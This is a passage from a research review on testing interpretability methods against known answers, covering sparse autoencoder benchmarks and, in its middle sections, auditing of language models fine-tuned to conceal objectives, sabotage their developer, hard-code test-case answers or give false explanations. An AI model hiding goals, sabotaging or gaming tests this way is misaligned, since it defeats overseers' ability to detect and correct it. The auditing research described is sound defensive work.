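No single version matches the trained SAE on every test. The trained SAE also leads by more when probes use five latents instead of one. On a later layer of Gemma, its lead with one latent was 0.05 for BatchTopK and 0.08 for JumpReLU. Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if these scores depended heavily on whether the SAE had learned the right directions.

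The editing score is the least informative. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An SAE that changes nothing should get about 0 on the first part and nearly 1 on the second, so an average near 0.5 doesn't show that the editing works. On the language model Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On the later Gemma layer, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their similarity there is almost uninformative.

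There is also a problem with calling the soft-frozen version random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its starting directions having a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is right, but a latent can still learn a good deal about the feature. Suppose that $\mathbf{r}$ is the latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ is a feature at right angles to it. The direction

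$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma's activation space. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, can learn freely. Since the interpretability test measures when a latent is active, the soft-frozen SAE may have scored well because it really had learned something.

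The frozen encoder is closer to a null control for this test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 in the BatchTopK version. So the interpretability score distinguishes learned activation patterns from mostly random ones, but it can't establish that the decoder directions are correct.

The baselines therefore make good scores weaker evidence that an SAE has learned the correct features, but they do not show that trained SAEs have learned the wrong ones. The ICML abstract similarly states that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and looking at the gap on each metric separately.

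Such comparisons sometimes find a clear difference. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examines a small network that forecasts stock-market volatility. The usual analysis found five families of concepts in the network's SAEs. When the researchers compared the effects of changing single latents with the effects of changing randomly chosen ones, only one family stood out, with effects about 4.5 times as large as the baseline.

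### Do separate runs agree?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the partly random SAEs score well because SAEs succeed largely by using nearly random directions efficiently. After 5% of its training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

If finished SAEs worked this way, two SAEs with different random starting points should learn different dictionaries. Later studies found considerable agreement between them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of the directions in an SAE with 512 latents had a match in a second run, compared with 87% for 4,096 latents and 54.5% for 32,768. Most of these directions therefore cannot be leftovers from the random start, though the 45.5% without a match in the largest SAE might be.

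*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that some of the disagreement between runs comes from a few huge activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Each run reconstructs that direction from different latents. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the 50 most important latents reappeared in a second run. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterward, the share rose to between 73% and 99.5%.

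Agreement between runs is also useful as a null control. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 could get high description scores, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues, but that their latents did not reappear across runs. Agreement doesn't prove that the latents are correct, though, because two SAEs may combine the same correlated features in the same wrong way. Detecting this error requires data with known, correlated features.

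### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test sparse autoencoders on data with known features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The features have different frequencies, and some tend to occur together. Most also belong to a hierarchy, like "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". A child feature can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent cannot be active together, just as one animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

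The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents. The F1 score measures how accurately a latent's activity indicates that its closest feature is active. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features that have been paired one to one.

Matryoshka SAEs did best of the five architectures on both scores, although their reconstructions were poor. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs, trained without labels, did not extract all of it.

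Several patterns match earlier findings on language models:

- SAEs detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes do.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.
- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of individual latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern.

A matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on what remains. It had the best reconstruction in the benchmark but poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how much the feature directions overlap by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. As the overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more while its MCC and F1 fell. It apparently used the overlap to find combinations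 of latents that fit the activations without corresponding to the true features. A researcher who measured only reconstruction would have concluded that it handled the harder data best.

### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and in the benchmark they are, so an architecture that fails there has "little hope on real LLMs". This easier-case argument requires the benchmark to be easier than a language model in every respect that matters.

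In some respects it clearly is. The features are linear by construction, and by the compressed-sensing rule, recovering them takes about $34\times\ln(16384/34)\approx210$ dimensions, while the benchmark has 768. By this measure, it has much more room to spare than the 100-dimensional data.

Features in the benchmark overlap, with an average similarity of about 0.15 between each feature and its nearest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would have an average nearest-neighbor similarity below 0.1. An SAE that fails on the benchmark because of overlap could therefore do better on a larger model.

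Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the right amount of correlation and hierarchy is unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, writes that they intentionally made the benchmark difficult, using problems already known to trouble SAEs. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the benchmark less convincing as a lower bound and its match with language models somewhat less impressive. In the benchmark's favor, Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy.

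The small dictionary limits the scores too. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, its MCC was about 0.87, so the 0.78 of the best SAE in the original tests should be compared with 0.87, not a perfect 1.

The ranking of architectures is less certain than those checks suggest. Korznikov and colleagues tested four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka better than JumpReLU and BatchTopK, though they had not tested plain TopK.

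Different training settings may explain the reversal. Korznikov and colleagues used 20 and 100 active latents, while the true average is 34. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that SAEs fail to separate the underlying features when the number of active latents is wrong. All four architectures did better with 100 than with 20. The benchmark's Matryoshka SAEs also used a modified training procedure meant to reduce the number of latents that almost never activate. The objection about the number of active latents doesn't apply to the 100-dimensional data, where the SAEs had the correct number.

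Further work on the benchmark raised the SAEs' low F1 scores without adding latents. Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, propose changes to the SAE, test them and build on the ones that worked. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and, with occasional human guidance, reached the probes' level of 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning and uses the reconstruction error to refine the encoder's first estimate. These improvements show that the original failures reflected particular SAEs and training procedures.

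The improved SAE may not work better on language models. Chanin reports that the refined encoder "seems to break" on them at its original setting, and that any benefit at weaker settings is hard to distinguish from noise. The evidence is limited because properly testing a single change on SAEBench, the usual collection of tests for language-model SAEs, can cost more than $1,000. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has since audited those tests. Chanin suspects that Claude partly tuned the SAE to the peculiarities of one synthetic model. Testing many changes on the same model makes this likely, so Chanin plans to build several synthetic models with different properties.

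## Language models trained to have a hidden behavior

To test more directly than synthetic features can whether a method helps reveal what a chatbot is hiding, researchers fine-tune a finished chat model (train it further on a smaller dataset) so that it keeps a secret, pursues a concealed objective or shows an odd habit. They then see whether investigators can identify the planted behavior. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

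The argument for using these models is that they are closer to the intended use than any other testbed. The target is a working language model, the investigator has no list of answers to choose from, and many of the planted behaviors are ones that safety researchers worry about.

### From one game to 56 models

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write that teams identified the objective by inspecting which SAE latents were active. The result shows that latents can lead people to a hidden objective, but because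 SAEs were one of several techniques in the exercise, it doesn't show that the same people would have missed the objective without them.

People who have learned the answer can't play such a game again, so later tests use AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

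AuditBench made these tests much broader. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, such as making up citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior with either sample conversations or documents that describe it (an idea from the 2025 game). They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting to the behavior, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

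The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
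| Fixing the first words of the reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of another agent's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Their success depends on an auxiliary model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than chat.

Tools that use activations helped only on some targets. On models that had learned from documents, with the weaker training against admissions, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same training against admissions, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, but they did help with one model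 that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found the skepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, although it found it in 15 of 16 with each of two of the prompting tools.

### Evidence that the agent could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent, by checking whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the planted behavior. Tools that scored well often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

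One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other cases the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. Steering toward honesty did harm, because the steered models often reported misbehavior they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

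A low success rate is therefore evidence against the combination of tool and agent. The SAE result refutes the claim that SAEs reliably help an agent like Haiku 4.5, but a more capable agent might have guessed correctly from the programming latents.

### A result that shrank

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave the investigator much less to do. Their investigator was a small auditor model that read one exchange with the target, together with a tool's output, and guessed the secret. The researchers trained three kinds of target: one that gives hints about a secret word, one that follows an encoded instruction, and one that tailors its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender.

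On ordinary prompts, SAEs and the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. (The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions as if they came from the last layer.) The same tools helped very little when Cywiński and colleagues applied them to versions of the models from before fine-tuning. This null control shows that the useful information came from the fine-tuning. When the auditor confronted the target directly, fixing the first words of the reply worked best and succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender.

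For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations toward the secrets and, for the secret word, made the interpretability tools unrealistically effective. In the final version, the training data contain ten times as many unrelated samples as samples about the secret.

### Marks of the training

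The reason for this correction was a finding by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\Big)$$

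Here $x_i$ is a text, $N$ is 10,000, and $h_j$ is the middle-layer activation vector at position $j$, one of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the planted behavior.

The vector $\bar\delta_j$ was easy to interpret. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and when the researchers translated its $\bar\delta_j$ into words, the top one was "Culinary". Across types of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Adding the vector to the activations while the model wrote also revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. A request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about a method for baking cakes.

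Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, its descriptions of 33 fine-tuned models. They compared this agent with others that could only chat with the models.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
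| 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks because 20 of the 33 models had learned false facts, and for those a grade of 2 only required naming the subject. An agent could earn it by answering "cake baking" without discovering that the model recommends baking at 450 degrees. Training on a correct cookbook would probably change a model in much the same way.

A method can pass by detecting traces of the fine-tuning that planted a behavior, rather than the behavior itself. The null control used by Cywiński and colleagues cannot rule this out, because a model that has not been fine-tuned has neither the hidden behavior nor the traces. A better control would be a model fine-tuned on documents about the same subject that don't teach the behavior. If a tool led investigators to conclude just as often that this model had the hidden behavior, the tool would be detecting the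 subject of the training data.

Minder and colleagues attribute the marks to overfitting. If every document is about cake, a model can lower its error by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they replaced each activation's component along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's. For example, if $\bar\delta_j$ points along the first axis and the activation is (4, 3) after fine-tuning and (1, 2) before, the replacement gives (1, 3). This raised the error on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried. On ordinary text it lowered the error in two of them, as expected if the marks are a form of overfitting.

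The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The behaviors auditors worry about may well arise in broad training, so a test that a method can pass by naming the subject of a narrow dataset is not a severe test of whether the method would find those behaviors.

### Does ordinary data remove the marks?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text into the training as possible without losing the planted behavior. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the marks considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, with the largest drop in the small Llama model. The marks may therefore have become harder to read partly because the behavior itself was weaker.

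To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods, and adjusted the training until nearly all the models with a given habit showed it about equally often. They then tried activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data is evidently not a dependable remedy, since in eight comparisons it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. With the logit lens, models trained with mixed data tended to be somewhat harder to read.

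Even when the habit was equally strong, the training method greatly affected how often it was detected. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers, possibly because the second group never saw the artificial training documents. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one habit to another and between the two base models, so a researcher's conclusion about a tool could have depended heavily on which model they tested.

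*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) advises against mixing in chat data by default. The researchers planted demographic biases in a medical question-answering model, and the resulting models had almost no readable marks before chat data was added. Adding it made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because they picked up the formatting of the added data. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, since the marks evidently depend on how researchers plant the behavior. Researchers can measure the marks in each model before deciding whether to add chat data.

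### Behaviors that nobody planted

If interpretability tools succeed partly by detecting traces of the training used to plant a behavior, they should do worse on behaviors that weren't planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviors in models' replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

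An agent read such a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. It could also use activation oracles, SAEs or a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies and after Claude Fable 5 optimized the prompts and settings overnight.

All three tools had done well in earlier tests on planted behaviors. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents using their tool beat baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. Some of the same people carried out the new study, so hostility to the tools can't explain the result.

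Karvonen and colleagues think the difference lies in what the tools have to find. A planted secret appears in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, so looking for active concepts that appear nowhere in the text can be enough to find a secret word. The cause of the random-number error is visible in the prompt, but the agent needs to know that the parameter names led to the error. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

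This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both the type of behavior and the question. The behaviors were natural rather than planted, and the agent already knew the behavior and had to judge its cause. A tool could be good at revealing unknown content but poor at explaining known behavior, whether or not anyone had planted it. Asking the same questions about prompt edits for planted behaviors would separate the effects of the two changes.

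### Failures that are not the tool's fault

Planting a behavior can also make a good method fail. One of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted was recommending lower doses for Asian patients. If a medical model trained to do this instead learned to recommend lower doses for everyone, a tool that correctly found no connection with race would fail the test because the answer key was wrong. To catch this, Wang and colleagues also counted how often each model gave the biased answer to matching cases that did not mention the patient's race.

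A secret can also be absent from a model's internal computation when a tool is applied. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to reveal its secret word without using the word internally. Nearly every technique failed when the secret-word model was asked direct questions.

Fine-tuning may also damage the model. *Pando*, the benchmark whose models follow a planted decision tree, reported no reliable benefit from the logit lens. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of its models and found that their chat quality was 86% of the original model's and that they scored only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them with a different method repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may explain part of its failure. This is only a correlation, however, and its direction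 varies. A method related to the logit lens recovered more about the bias from race-biased medical models with better medical accuracy, but less from gender-biased ones with better chat quality.

Even an undamaged model can be a poor test of interpretability methods if questioning it is enough to reveal the hidden behavior. *Pando* controls for this by training some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. Each of the 720 models makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

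| Additional information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| SAE latents | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, no tool did better than asking them. When they did not, gradients and relevance patching, which like gradients follows a decision back to the input, added three to five points. The design also prevents the agent from passing just by detecting traces of the fine-tuning, since these could reveal at most that the training was about buying cars, which the agent already knew.

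### Catching saboteurs and clearing the innocent

The most realistic exercise so far tested a whole audit rather than one tool. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, applied the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't extend to models that hide it.

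The benign models are a valuable addition because success rates on AuditBench don't measure false alarms. Every target there has a hidden behavior, and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. But two benign models are very few, since an auditor that wrongly flags 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time.

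## How to tell a testbed artifact from a method's failure

When a method fails a known-answer test, the fault may lie with the method, the network, the answer key or the score. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that most ways of evaluating explanations don't show which is at fault. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) gives an example with chest X-rays. GradCAM's maps pointed to the region people had marked as diseased in 11% of cases for one network and 58% for a retrained version. Both networks had an AUROC of 0.84 and the method was the same, so the difference came from the network.

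The cases so far suggest seven things to look for, in passes as well as failures:

- A known answer that is also the only right one. Otherwise the test may mark a correct output as wrong.
- An oracle that passes. If an ideal solution built from the ground truth fails, nobody can blame a method for failing.
- Controls that fail. If random noise or an edge detector passes, or if the method does equally well on a null control, a pass means very little.
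- A testbed that meets the method's stated assumptions. Otherwise the test refutes a claim that nobody made.
- A second score that agrees. This rules out a verdict that depends on one peculiarity of the measurement.
- A changed testbed that gives the same result. If critics call some feature unrealistic, researchers can make it realistic and see whether the failure persists.
- An outside cause, meaning an explanation of the failure that does not mention the testbed. The failure should then recur wherever that cause is present.

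### A benchmark with two right answers

Researchers who generate a dataset know how they assigned the labels, but a network may learn to predict them in some other way. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for defining the correct answer independently of the model. *XAI-Units* (2025) treats answers derived from synthetic data as reliable only when researchers have also built the model by hand.

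Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second right answer in three of four popular benchmarks. In one benchmark, every graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) has either a "house" or a ring attached, and the answer key marks the attached shape. Both shapes have five nodes, but the house has six edges and the ring has five, so nodes average 2.08 edges in every graph with a house and 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can classify every graph correctly from this average, without recognizing a house.

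One of the three networks they trained apparently did so. An attribution method called CAM scored 0.769 on it against the official key, where guessing gives about 0.5. CAM scored 1.0 against a new key that marked the nodes with more than three edges.

Fontanesi and colleagues wrote the new key after looking at the explanations, which makes the perfect score less impressive. They believe two networks on another benchmark relied on the shapes, yet integrated gradients' score for those networks also rose to 1.0 with the new key, so the method may simply favor nodes with many edges. Adding one edge to a ring graph, far from the ring, would be a more direct test. The network's answer should change if it relies on the average, but not if it detects a house.

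An answer key can be wrong even when the labels have only one explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that looks only for rings and answers "house" when it finds none, so an explanation that leaves out the house is correct. A network may also recognize a shape from only part of it, in which case an explanation that marks the rest would be wrong.

### Known members that look random

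Controls take little effort to run, yet some published benchmarks would have failed one. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that picking a random node or edge can recover the official answers of some graph benchmarks.

Researchers can run a similar check on a real language model if they know a few right answers. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines whether the direction that represents refusing a request lies among the directions that represent moral content. It measures the length of a direction's component inside the space spanned by three moral directions, where 1 means the direction lies entirely inside that space.

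The oracle check scored moral directions that had not been used to build the space. At the token where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct decides whether to refuse, these scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Five percent of random directions drawn to match the activations scored above 0.557. The known moral directions therefore did not stand out from random ones, so a low score for refusal would not have shown that refusal is separate from morality.

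The activations at that token vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions. The typical component of a random direction in any three of them is about

$$\sqrt{3/14.7}\approx0.45$$

which is as high as the scores of the moral directions. At other tokens, where the activations vary in more dimensions, the same measure may work.

### Changing the score or the testbed

Two reasonable scores can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose the true importances of three inputs are (3, 2, 1), and one explanation gives (6, 4, 2) while another gives (2, 3, 1). The second is closer in Euclidean distance (1.4 against 3.7), but the first ranks the inputs correctly and has a higher cosine similarity (1 against 0.93). Someone who only wants to know which input matters most should prefer the first. If the verdict changes with the choice of score, it can still be right, but only about the property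 that score measures.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on equally common features, then on features with more realistic, long-tailed frequencies. Three SAE architectures did badly on both versions. TopK was near-perfect only on the first, so its pass was an artifact of the unrealistic frequencies.

### An audit of SAE benchmarks

*SAEBench* (2025) collects several metrics for SAEs because researchers had tended to optimize only the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin, who helped develop it, later audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and rejected two.

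In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe to recognize a profession from data in which, say, all the doctors are men, so the probe partly learns to detect men. They then switch off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they train one probe for each of several professions, switch off the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and measure how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others. $N$ is usually 10 for both metrics.

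Chanin examined the metrics through three "lenses", the first of which was the noise between reruns. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for sae-probes, which tests how well a few latents predict labels in 113 datasets. It was 4.4% for SCR and 39% for TPP. The average TPP score was only 0.025, and by Chanin's formula, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.04 to show that one was better.

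Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared each metric's ranking of them with a ranking by how well their directions matched the true features. At the usual setting, TPP's ranking had almost no correlation with the true one (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse at the latter setting. A synthetic version of sparse probing, the type of test that sae-probes uses, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.87.

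Chanin also built an oracle, an SAE with exactly the right directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The audit doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that too many latents were switched off. In the synthetic tasks, the unwanted attribute consists of one or two features, so the oracle represents it with only one or two latents. Switching off ten therefore removes at least eight unrelated ones. An SAE that spreads the attribute over several latents would lose fewer useful ones. If this is right, the oracle should do much better when researchers switch off only one or two latents.

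On this explanation, the oracle's low score could partly be a testbed artifact, since gender in a real model may involve many features. The third lens avoids this problem by using a real model. Chanin trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 training checkpoints. At the usual setting, TPP rose during training, but SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. When 50 or more latents were switched off, TPP fell for all four. Taken at face value, the falling scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

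The third lens was also a test of whether a metric's differences between SAEs are larger than its own fluctuations. Apart from the reconstruction measures, sae-probes did best, with differences more than five times as large as the fluctuations. For TPP at the usual setting, the differences and fluctuations were about the same size. But when Chanin compared four similar versions of one architecture, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished them with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

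The degraded controls gave mixed results. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE for Gemma, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, as they should. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 because it doesn't use the decoder, and an SAE with random weights still scored 0.745 on it. The best metric therefore failed a check that both rejected metrics passed. Researchers need both the oracle and the degraded controls, because SCR can distinguish a broken SAE from an intact one and still rank a perfect SAE below a mediocre one.

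One part of the case for rejecting SCR is weaker than Chanin suggests, though the case doesn't depend on it. When Chanin changed the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, a difference Chanin considers too large to be noise. But each new dataset had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two random rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

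### The cases compared

The table applies the checks to the main cases. If a check appears in neither column, nobody has run it or its result is unclear.

| Study | What failed or passed | Checks met | Checks not met | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, random weights | Guided backpropagation failed | outside cause | controls, second score, changed testbed (in part) | the method, for explaining the choice of class |
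| Sixt and colleagues | LRP with the $z^+$ rule failed | changed testbed, outside cause | controls | the method |
| Sundararajan and Taly | Integrated gradients failed on MNIST | none | second score | the score |
| Shah and colleagues | Plain gradients marked the null block | known answer, outside cause | changed testbed | the method, for explaining single predictions |
| Adebayo and colleagues, planted tags | Maps marked a tag that researchers knew about | known answer | controls | the score |
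| Conmy and colleagues | ACDC found compiled circuits | known answer, assumptions | controls | the testbed |
| Gupta and colleagues | Plain EAP came last of five methods | known answer (mostly) | changed testbed | undecided |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-4 missed exceptions in functions | known answer, outside cause | second score | one variant, the GPT-4 agent |
| *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* | Recall accepted descriptions that were too broad | known answer, changed testbed, outside cause | none | the score |
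| Heap and colleagues | Descriptions of SAE latents scored well | outside cause | controls, second score | the score |
| Sutter and colleagues | Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm | outside cause | controls, changed testbed | one variant, nonlinear maps |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Three of four SAE architectures missed most features | known answer, oracle, assumptions, changed testbed | outside cause | three variants, or their training |
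| Sheshadri and colleagues | Activation tools gave an agent little help | known answer | second score | one variant, the tool with that agent |
| Minder and colleagues | Activation differences revealed the fine-tuning | known answer | changed testbed | the testbed |
| Fontanesi and colleagues | CAM scored 0.769 | controls | known answer | the testbed |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | SCR and TPP misjudged SAEs | known answer, changed testbed | outside cause | the score |

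Guided backpropagation's failure counts against the method, though only for explaining the choice of class. The example in which a panda became a busby showed the same weakness without random weights. If the similarity scores were the only evidence, the table would list the score or the testbed as the cause, given the faults that Binder and colleagues and Yona and Greenfeld found in the weight test.

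When changing the testbed makes a method's failure disappear, the failure counts as an artifact only if the change makes the test more like the method's intended use. Plain gradients fail on BlockMNIST when the digit's position varies, but not when the digit is always in the top block. This failure doesn't count as an artifact, because objects in ordinary photographs also appear in different places, which makes the version with the moving digit more realistic in this respect.

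For the SAEs, TopK's success on equally common features took the place of an oracle, so the entry does not attribute the failures to the data or to SAEs in general. It names both the three architectures and their training because nobody has determined whether the architectures or the training caused the failures.

### When every failure has an excuse

A method's defender can also use any of these seven checks to dismiss an unwelcome result, because almost any testbed is unrealistic in some respect and there is nearly always another score to try. According to Akhavan Rahnama, the black-box model may be at fault in every kind of evaluation except one, which uses simple models whose workings are known. But a defender can excuse a failure on a simple model too, because the method was designed for black boxes. Someone who accepted both excuses could never count any failure against any method.

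Akhavan Rahnama objects to weight randomization because a randomized network might still make meaningful predictions, in which case its maps should not change much. This is easy to check by measuring the randomized network's accuracy. Hedström and colleagues did so and found that their networks performed at chance, so the objection does not apply to those networks.

Repairing a test can also weaken it. Yona and Greenfeld warn that their corrected version of the weight test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Defenders who keep adjusting a test until their method passes should have to show that a worthless method still fails it.

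The best protection is for defenders to say in advance what they would accept as a failure. Lee and colleagues ask for clear criteria of success and failure in any claim about the cause of a model's errors. For a known-answer test, a defender should write down at least the following before running it:

- what the method is supposed to recover, and on which kinds of network;
- the score, the passing mark and how many settings of the method they will try;
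- what the oracle and the controls must score for the test to count;
- which part of the claim they will give up if the test counts and the method fails.

If they later blame the testbed anyway, Popper's rule for rescuing a theory applies, and they owe a new prediction that could fail.

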